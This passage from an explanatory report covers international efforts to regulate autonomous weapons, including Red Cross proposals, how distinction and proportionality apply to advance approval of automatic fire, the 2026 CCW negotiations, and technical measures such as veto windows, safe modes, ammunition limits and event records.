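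The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. Under the restrictions it proposed in 2021, these other weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, and their use should be limited in time, area and scale. Users should keep them away from civilians and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

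Under these proposals, an automatic gun could shoot at incoming rockets within strict limits but could never fire at a sniper without human approval. The Red Cross and the United States are therefore much closer on interception than on automatic counter-fire, which the US directive permits if senior officials approve.

### Applying the law in advance

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty to take precautions includes doing everything feasible to check the target, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties most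 fully, does not bind the United States or Türkiye, but American policy accepts the same basic principles.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. That person therefore has to apply the three rules to every attack the weapon might plausibly make while it is on.

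Suppose a captain is considering switching a close-in gun to automatic for an hour. Distinction requires the captain to ask whether anything harmless nearby, such as a helicopter or a low-flying airliner, could match the gun's firing rule. Proportionality requires asking whether bullets that miss might hit fishing boats, and whether the protection is worth that risk. Precautions would include checking flight schedules, choosing the narrowest firing rule that still stops missiles, and telling a sailor to switch the gun off if a civilian aircraft approaches.

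Average risk can mislead a commander who is deciding whether to approve automatic fire for a whole day. If a gun protecting a base scatters fragments over a nearby road that is crowded for one hour a day and nearly empty for the rest, the average risk over 24 hours looks low, but an interception during the crowded hour could kill many people. The commander should be able to justify automatic fire for that hour too, or exclude that hour from the approval.

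The result also depends on what counts as the attack. If switching on the gun is a single attack, a commander could weigh the total harm from all its bursts against their total benefit, but if each burst is a separate attack, every one has to be proportionate. The second reading protects civilians better, because the benefits of other bursts can't offset the harm from an unjustifiable one.

The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet. A supervisor with 12 seconds to veto an attack may be able to do so, but a tank crew cannot stop an interception already under way. The law requires only feasible precautions, so the crew has to check beforehand, for example for soldiers or civilians close enough to be hit by the interceptor's fragments. Advance approval is easiest to defend where the surroundings are predictable, which is often the case on the open sea but seldom in a town.

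### What limits can and cannot do

People who defend advance approval argue that judgment need not happen at the moment of firing. War on the Rocks places it in the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. If a commander restricts the targets, area and duration tightly enough, the remaining possibilities may be few enough to assess beforehand. A simple estimate shows how much each limit contributes:

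*expected mistakes = harmless aircraft per hour × hours × chance that one matches the firing rule*

Suppose six harmless aircraft an hour pass through a gun's full area, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of matching its firing rule. The table's last column shows what happens if an unforeseen fault, such as a broken radar setting, raises that chance to one in ten.

| Limits on automatic fire | Harmless aircraft exposed | Expected mistakes, as planned | Expected mistakes, with the fault |
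|---|---|---|---|
| Full area, 24 hours | 144 | 0.14 | 14 |
| Full area, 1 hour | 6 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| One third of the area, 1 hour | 2 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

If the firing rule fails, limits on when and where the weapon can fire still protect any aircraft that stays out of the area during the permitted time, even if the software misclassifies it. This works only if the limits do not depend on the same software. A separate timer and a physical stop that keeps the gun from turning towards an airport are more reliable than limits coded into that software.

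The main objection to advance approval is that people can approve only the circumstances they have imagined. Even in the last row, two harmless aircraft enter the area, and one might be an airliner diverted by a medical emergency. A limit makes this less likely but does not help anyone recognise the airliner, so a supervisor still needs a usable veto window. If the window is too short, the commander has to accept the remaining risk or leave the weapon off.

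Homeland Security Newswire adds that testing a weapon before deployment may be less informative if the weapon keeps learning afterward. An enemy could use camouflage or false signals to distort what it learns. The US directive requires further testing after changes to a system. If a weapon needed senior review, it must be reviewed again when its algorithms change substantially. A weapon that rewrote its own targeting rules in combat could change faster than anyone could review it. Armies can avoid this by locking the software before use and installing updates only after testing them. Homeland Security Newswire does not claim that the drones in the 2026 reports from Ukraine learned this way, so the problem still mostly concerns future weapons.

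### The expert group's September text

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to write elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

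The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which existing law already forbids. States were not to make or acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but they could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

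The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Shortly before that, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the group understood its description of these weapons to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to the United Nations transcript. A weapon counts if it chooses its own targets from a category, such as a type of vehicle, but attacking only a particular formation that people have picked out does not by itself make it count. The US directive makes almost the same distinction.

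On this reading, a ship's gun with an automatic mode could count as a lethal autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot. That would help inspectors, who can examine a weapon's capabilities more easily than they can predict how a crew will use it in battle. It would also bring many existing defences under any future rules, which would give their owners a reason to keep those rules weak.

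States agreed on the wording but not on what it meant. Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no new standard. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as an incomplete reflection of the group's progress but a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. The report is therefore good evidence that states accept the language of human control, but only weak evidence that they agree on how much control it requires.

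### From 163 votes to a weaker mandate

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and by September 2026 more than 70 states backed this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

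ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument and argue that existing law is sufficient. They are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. But these rules do not specify how much a supervisor must know, how long a veto window must be, or whether a machine may ever select a person as a target. Two governments can therefore answer these questions very differently and both claim to obey the law.

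The decision fell to a review conference of the CCW's members in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The 163 votes in New York counted for less in Geneva, partly because fewer states belong to the CCW and partly because an "instrument" need not be binding.

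*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m., a draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer included them. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in private, but other accounts agree that the dispute over "negotiate" shaped the result.

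The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, but the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

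A binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, so the main military powers could stay out. Løvold argues that treaty supporters should now work outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, and neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage its members from buying guns that fire at people automatically. It would probably change little for ship and vehicle defences, because even the Red Cross would allow them to fire at missiles and rockets.

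### Measures that work within a second

Engineers and commanders do not have to wait for a treaty. The measures available to them differ greatly in how quickly they work.

| Measure | When it takes effect | Can it prevent a first mistaken shot? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target, area and ammunition | Immediately | Yes, if the shot falls outside them | Long use in service, but no public error rates |
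| Automatic return to a safe mode | Under a second after it detects a fault | Yes, if it detects the fault in time | A manual version failed in 2003 |
| Earlier detection | Seconds before firing | Yes, if a person uses the time well | Known radar ranges, but little on how crews use the extra time |
| Event records | Hours to months afterwards | No | Navy use, but none between rivals in this setting |
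| Hotlines and incident agreements | Minutes to days afterwards, apart from rules agreed in advance | Seldom | Use between governments, but not for automatic weapons |

Limits on ammunition can end an escalating exchange of fire between two guns. In the earlier example, a ten-round burst led to about 2,250 rounds in ten seconds because each reply was a fifth larger than the burst before it. If each gun could fire only 50 rounds before a person reset it, the exchange would end after about three seconds and 100 rounds. If only one side had the limit, the total would be no more than about 120. However, an enemy could use decoys to make the gun fire its 50 rounds and then attack before anyone reset it.

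A weapon could return to a safe mode automatically when a timer runs out, IFF stops working or it loses its link to the supervisor. The safe mode for a gun that fires at people is to hold fire, but the choice is less obvious for a missile defence, because holding fire might get the crew killed. The enemy could also jam the link to disable the gun. A reasonable compromise is to return to human approval when there is time for it, and to keep automatic fire only against the fastest threats.

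How operators take a weapon out of safe mode matters as much as how it enters that mode. In 2003, an order to ready Patriot launchers caused a missile launch because the batteries were still in automatic mode. A safer design would require separate actions to ready the launcher and to restore automatic fire. The closest successful example is a five-second pause in stock market trading in 2010, after which trading steadied, but a weapon that paused that long could not stop a rocket fired from across the street.

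### Gaining time

Earlier detection adds directly to the veto window. Every extra kilometre of detection range gives a supervisor 3.3 s against a missile at 300 m/s, but only 1.1 s against one at 900 m/s. In the earlier example, a ship that first detected the fast missile at 15 km had a window of 0.4 s. To reach the three-second minimum in the ARI brief, it would have to detect the missile about 2.3 km farther away. A radar aircraft or another ship closer to the threat could provide this earlier detection, if the data link works.

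The experiments on volunteers and the Gettysburg accident suggest that extra time does not guarantee a better decision. A navy could use a simulator to measure how much extra time helps, showing crews the same false tracks with time limits of 3, 12 and 60 s. Only half the crews would get a separate list of friendly aircraft still in the air.

### Records and agreements after a shot

Event records can help prevent future mistaken shots, although they cannot stop one as it happens. The US directive requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit and a way to monitor whether changes in a weapon or its surroundings call for new tests. A useful record would include what each sensor detected, which firing rule applied, who had switched the weapon on and what the supervisor saw. It should also include alarms that did not lead to a shot.

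The Pentagon's monitoring of AI projects seems uneven. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it cannot reliably show how common these problems are across the department.

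Records might also help a government show a rival that an attack was accidental, if the rival believed that nobody had edited them. The government could partly address concerns about editing by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file soon after the incident and releasing the file later. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the file since then, but the file might have been false from the start. The government would also have to reveal how its sensors work, which it may consider worse than being suspected of a deliberate attack.

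Agreements on military incidents can help prevent them. In a 1972 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union included a rule that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. A similar rule today would affect slew-to-cue, because a gun that automatically turned towards a passing ship could break the rule without firing. The agreement also gave the two navies a regular way to discuss complaints, which both kept using through later crises. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better relations in the 1970s.

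Hotlines help only if someone uses them. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, where it landed without killing anyone. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the accident immediately. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers in August for failing to follow procedures. The missile was in the air for only a few minutes, and Pakistan did not fire back. An automatic system that answered launches with launches would have fired before anyone in India could have used the hotline.
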